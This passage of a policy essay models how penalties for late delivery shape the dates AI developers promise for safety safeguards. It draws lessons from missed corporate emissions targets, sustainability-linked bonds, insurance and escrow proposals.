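To put months on this, suppose the safeguard has an even chance of being ready within 12 months and about a two-thirds chance of taking between 7 and 20. (Technically, *T* is lognormal, with a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5. This gives it a long tail of bad overruns.)

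| Penalty for each month late | Date the developer promises | Chance of missing it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* or less | The earliest it can | Close to 100% | Up to 13.6*g* |
| 2*g* | 12 months | 50% | 18.8*g* |
| 3*g* | 14.9 months | 33% | 21.5*g* |
| 5*g* | 18.3 months | 20% | 24.9*g* |
| 10*g* | 22.8 months | 10% | 29.5*g* |

A penalty smaller than *g* has no effect on the promised date. The developer gains more from each month it takes off the date than it will lose to the penalty, so it promises the earliest date that anyone will believe. It does the same if it can move the date whenever it likes, because then it is never officially late.

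The developer's promised date depends on the penalty it expects to pay. If a regulator charges 5*g* but catches and penalizes only 40% of slips, the developer treats the penalty as 2*g* and promises 12 months instead of 18.3. The regulator could restore the later date by raising the charge to 12.5*g*, or by keeping it at 5*g* and penalizing every slip.

A release gate doesn't make promised dates more realistic, because the developer loses the same sales whatever date it announced. The developer has good reason to keep a realistic schedule for its own use, but no reason to publish it.

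Flat fines also work poorly. With the finishing times above, a single fine for missing the date has to exceed about 22*g* before the developer does better by promising a realistic date than by promising the earliest one and paying the fine. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would be enough only if each month cut from the promised timeline were worth less than about $45,000 to the developer. Once the developer has missed the date, a flat fine gives it no reason to finish.

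Larger penalties also discourage developers from promising anything. Let *g* be $1 million, and suppose a promise would be worth $20 million to the developer if it could name today's date. At a penalty of $2 million for each late month, the best available promise costs the developer $18.8 million in postponement and expected penalties, so it gains $1.2 million by promising. At $5 million a month, the best promise costs $24.9 million, so the developer makes none. Any developer that values the promise at between $18.8 million and $24.9 million would likewise promise at the lower penalty but not at the higher one. OpenAI's narrower legal framework is a milder version of this response. Lawmakers can prevent it by requiring developers to name a date, but this imposes a cost on those that would otherwise have made no promise.

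The model also assumes that the work stays the same. In practice, a developer that owes $5 million for every late month can save $5 million by skipping a month of tests. A monthly penalty therefore needs a reliable outside check on whether the safeguard works.

### When the developer's own forecast is wrong

The calculation above assumes that the developer knows its own odds. Suppose it honestly believes it has an even chance of finishing within 8 months, when the true figure is 12. Facing a penalty of 5*g*, it promises 12.2 months, which it thinks leaves a 20% chance of being late. The real chance is 49%, because the penalty led it to add the intended margin to a forecast that was too short.

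A regulator could push the promised date back to 18.3 months by raising the penalty to about 20*g*, but this would lead many developers to stop announcing dates. Correcting the arithmetic mistake in the forecast would be less burdensome.

*Reference class forecasting* predicts when a project will finish while ignoring most of its details. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one overran its plan, and adjusts the new plan accordingly. If four-fifths of comparable projects took no more than 2.3 times as long as planned, a developer with an 8-month plan could promise about 18 months, with a 20% risk of overrunning. The method gives a range of likely finishing times, and the penalty for lateness determines how much of that range the developer has to allow for.

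Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first use of reference class forecasting, a method based on Daniel Kahneman's Nobel-winning work in psychology, on a real project, a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The city opened a shortened line in 2014, years late and far over budget. The scheme had changed so much by then that the result is a poor test of the original forecast, but it does show that adjusting a forecast at the planning stage is no substitute for managing the project afterwards.

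The British Treasury uses a related method across government. It asks officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration by an *optimism-bias uplift*, a percentage that depends on the type of project. They may reduce the uplift if they can show that they have dealt with particular risks. This is reasonable, since some projects are better planned than others, but it also lets the people who made an optimistic estimate argue that it doesn't need correcting.

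The main difficulty for AI safety work is finding a reference class of similar past projects. Anthropic's archive of old Roadmap goals is one of the few public records that preserve first deadlines, and its seven closed goals are of very different kinds. One slipped by 138 days and another finished 87 days early, so a developer that wanted a short deadline could choose a precedent that supported it. AI may also be speeding up some of this work, which would make forecasts based on older projects too pessimistic. Developers could still start keeping the data, including the original date of every goal they later move or drop.

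### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies have made thousands of dated promises to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, usually with no formal penalty for missing them. These promises are a useful test of what happens when *p* depends on reputation alone.

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets expired in 2020. The companies had reported the targets to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. The study looked for the result of each target, then checked whether the press, investors or rating agencies had responded.

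| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that they met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported that they missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it or moved it into the future | 320 | 31% |

A target can disappear from a company's reporting, as one did at the Finnish airline Finnair. In 2017 Finnair promised to cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), its financial statements for 2020 did not mention that target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

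Some of the 320 companies had presumably met their targets and stopped reporting. The researchers could check 117 that had promised an absolute cut in emissions, and found that 63% would have missed. If the rest were similar, about 200 of the 320 missed their targets. Adding the 88 that admitted missing theirs gives a failure rate of about 28%, with only three in ten failures recorded as failures in the data.

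Missing a target had almost no consequences. Lu and colleagues found no significant change in the failed companies' share prices, trading volumes, environmental ratings, press sentiment or shareholder proposals. Newspapers covered three of the 88 admitted failures and none of the disappearances. Including the probable failures among the companies that went quiet, about 1% of companies that missed a target got press coverage for it. With a 1% chance of coverage, the harm from bad publicity would have to be 200*g* per month of delay to have the same effect as a certain penalty of 2*g*. Announcing a new target brought wide coverage and better ratings, so *g* was well above zero.

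Companies seem to have risked more by admitting a missed emissions target than by missing it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 16 of those companies plainly said they had missed. The three that the press covered, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted it. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reports that the shares of FedEx and Kraft Heinz then fell relative to the market, and that both companies later faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two companies are too few to show much about share prices, but other executives can still conclude that admitting a miss is risky.

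These results only partly fit the model. Under the model, companies facing no real penalty should have promised the impossible, but most of those that reported a result had met their target. The pandemic helped by cutting many companies' emissions in 2020. Some companies presumably cared about the target or had other reasons to save energy. Others probably chose an easy target, since it can earn much the same praise as a hard one when few readers can tell the difference. Alison Taylor, a sustainability expert at New York University, told Trellis that people in the field sometimes privately admit to treating targets as "stealth marketing". Anthropic completed five of the first seven goals in its Roadmap on or close to their original dates, which could likewise reflect either commitment or easy goals.

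Lu and colleagues suggest that companies announce their results on a date fixed in advance, as they do with profits. AI developers could do this cheaply. If each developer had to publish a quarterly report on the outcome of every safety promise that had come due, including those it had withdrawn, reporters would not have to search archives to find slips. In the model, this requirement has the same effect as catching all slips instead of 40% of them, without raising any fine.

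### Bonds that cost more after a missed target

Some companies have gone further and attached money to their climate targets by issuing *sustainability-linked bonds*, which pay investors more interest if the company fails to meet a stated target by a stated date. The Italian energy company Enel issued the first in 2019. The usual penalty is an extra quarter of a percentage point on the annual interest rate. In Euromoney's *Will complacent SLB structures wreck the market?*, Gordon Kingsley, a banker at Crédit Agricole, explained the figure by saying "it is because it is", which gives no reason for its size.

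Enel, the largest corporate issuer, missed its end-of-2023 target for reducing emissions per unit of electricity generated, which raised the interest rate on ten bonds worth about $11 billion. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* put the cost at €25 million a year, and up to about €96 million in total if all the bonds ran their full term. Enel had also linked a €13.5 billion credit line to the target, but the penalty there was only five basis points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That would be less than €7 million a year if Enel borrowed the full amount.

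Enel paid the penalty without trying to avoid it, unlike most of the companies in the CDP data. But the penalty could hardly have improved its forecast, because the Italian and Spanish governments made power companies run their coal plants for longer to avoid shortages after Russia invaded Ukraine. GlobalCapital concluded that Enel's reputation had not suffered, and thought reputational damage would probably have hurt it more than the payment. An AI developer could be in a similar position if a government asked it to release a model early, and a contract would need to specify in advance who pays in that case.

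The extra interest on Enel's bonds went to its lenders, not to the people affected by its emissions. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* reported that, on the day of Enel's notice, a bond with the higher rate outperformed a comparable one without it. Some responsible investors avoid such bonds because they don't want to profit from a company's failure, according to IPE, a magazine for pension funds. Others see the extra interest as compensation for holding the debt of a company that may now face tougher policies.

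A sustainability-linked bond also works much like a flat fine. A company that meets its target a year late still pays the higher rate until the bond matures, so catching up saves it nothing on the bond. The higher rate applies only after the target date, so a company can reduce the fine by choosing a later date. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, examined 208 bonds issued up to the end of 2021 and found that each extra 25 basis points of penalty went with a target date later by 11% of the bond's life.

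For a ten-year bond with the average target date, this moves the date from about 5.7 years after issue to 6.8, so doubling the penalty from 25 to 50 basis points raises the total the company might pay by only about half.

Ul Haq and Doumbia treat late dates as a loophole, and companies do seem to have put the date where it would save them the most money. Target dates fall about 57% of the way through the lives of bonds with penalties, but about 36% of the way through for bonds that instead reward success with a lower interest rate. Heavy polluters were also more likely to set late dates, perhaps because they have more work to do, but the difficulty of the work doesn't easily explain the gap between the two kinds of bond. In the model, a company that faces a larger penalty should promise a later and safer date, so late dates may also reflect caution.

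Many issuers can also repay the bond early, before the penalty has cost them much. For bonds with penalties, the average charge for early repayment was 15.4 basis points, about half the average penalty. A typical issuer may save money overall even if it misses its target and pays the penalty. Ul Haq and Doumbia cite a comparison of 102 of these bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. It found that attaching a target saved issuers 29.2 basis points on average, while the average penalty was 26.6. Other researchers have found smaller savings, so this result is less settled than the loopholes are.

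Evidence is mixed on how hard the targets are. The Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a think tank, reviewed 24 bonds and judged that 14 had met their targets or were likely to, while four had an even chance and three were unlikely to succeed (Sustainable Investor's *Over Half of SLBs Likely to Hit Targets*). Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor have since missed targets and had to pay, so not every target was trivial. But de Witte (2026), in *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*, points out that investors have no accepted way to measure ambition, so a company with a demanding target can't distinguish itself from one with an easy one. Many targets also leave out the emissions of suppliers and customers, which are usually the larger share.

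Issuers may be responding to the failures as the model predicts. IPE's *Sustainability-linked bond market looks for 2026 breakthrough* forecast that they would set more realistic targets after a string of misses. Many seem to have stopped making these promises instead. By de Witte's figures, issuance in the European Union has fallen by more than two-thirds since 2021, and in 2025 these bonds made up 0.8% of the money that EU issuers raised through bonds. Accusations of greenwashing and doubts about whether the bonds work probably explain part of the fall, so we can't attribute all of it to the penalties.

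### Putting money behind an AI promise

No AI developer appears to have staked money on finishing a safeguard by a certain date. Existing proposals mostly tie payments to disasters, and only indirectly to whether developers keep their promises.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a high annual return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. At an estimated return of 10% to 14% a year, five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

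The developer's rate would also depend on an independent index of its safety practices, and this part of the rate could penalise a late safeguard. But the penalty would be small. If a developer's share of the fund is $100 million and a missing safeguard raises its rate from 10% to 14%, it pays an extra $4 million a year, which the model in the opening example earns in little more than a day. Someone would also have to compile the index. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that investors know far too little about AI companies to price these risks unaided, so the bonds can't replace safety standards, audits and the work that insurers do before they agree to cover a risk.

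Ordinary insurance has a clear advantage over a sustainability-linked bond because an insurer loses money if a missing safeguard leads to a claim, whereas Enel's lenders gained when Enel missed its target. The insurer therefore has a reason to ask whether the safeguard is ready, and it can charge more or refuse cover if it isn't. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) similarly argues that insurance would reduce developers' incentive to understate their risks. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would go further and make insurance compulsory, as it is for nuclear power, with developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, whether or not they were careless.

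But insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for much of the damage. Developers already have some insurance. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. If insurers don't check on promised safeguards, an insured developer has less to fear from delivering them late than an uninsured one.

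Escrow would be more direct. The developer would deposit money with an independent party, which would return it when the work was finished but keep part of it for each month of delay. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list escrow among several speculative ways for the United States to back a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They warn that the penalty has to exceed what the country could gain by breaking its promise, and that sums that look enormous today could become trivial if AI makes the economy grow very fast. A promise never to do something also has no natural date for returning the deposit. Escrow suits a promised safeguard much better, because the work has an end and delays are usually measured in months.

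The developer that gains $1 million for each month it takes off its promise would promise 18.3 months if it were charged $5 million for each late month. A $60 million deposit would cover a full year of delay, and the work would run later than that only about 3% of the time. An outside body would have to decide whether the safeguard was finished, and the developer must not be able to change the date or withdraw the money. The forfeited money could pay for independent testing of the model, which would at least give something back to the people who had been waiting for protection.

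A private escrow might violate the rule against contractual penalties if nobody in the contract loses money from the delay, so a law would be a safer basis for the charge. The charge would also be far too small to keep an unsafe model off the market. At $5 million a month, a developer earning $100 million a month would release the model and pay. A release gate can prevent that, but it doesn't encourage developers to promise honest dates, so a regulator that wanted to do both would need to combine the gate with the charge.

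The regulator still can't see *g*, the value of an early promise, so it can't know whether $5 million is five times too much or half of what it needs. But it can estimate this from how often developers miss their dates. If the effective penalty is 5*g* and developers forecast well, they should miss about one date in five. If they miss half, either the penalty is too low, too many slips go unpunished, or the forecasts are too optimistic. Comparing the promised dates with the developers' internal schedules would help to show which. A developer that never misses has probably left itself more time than it needs.
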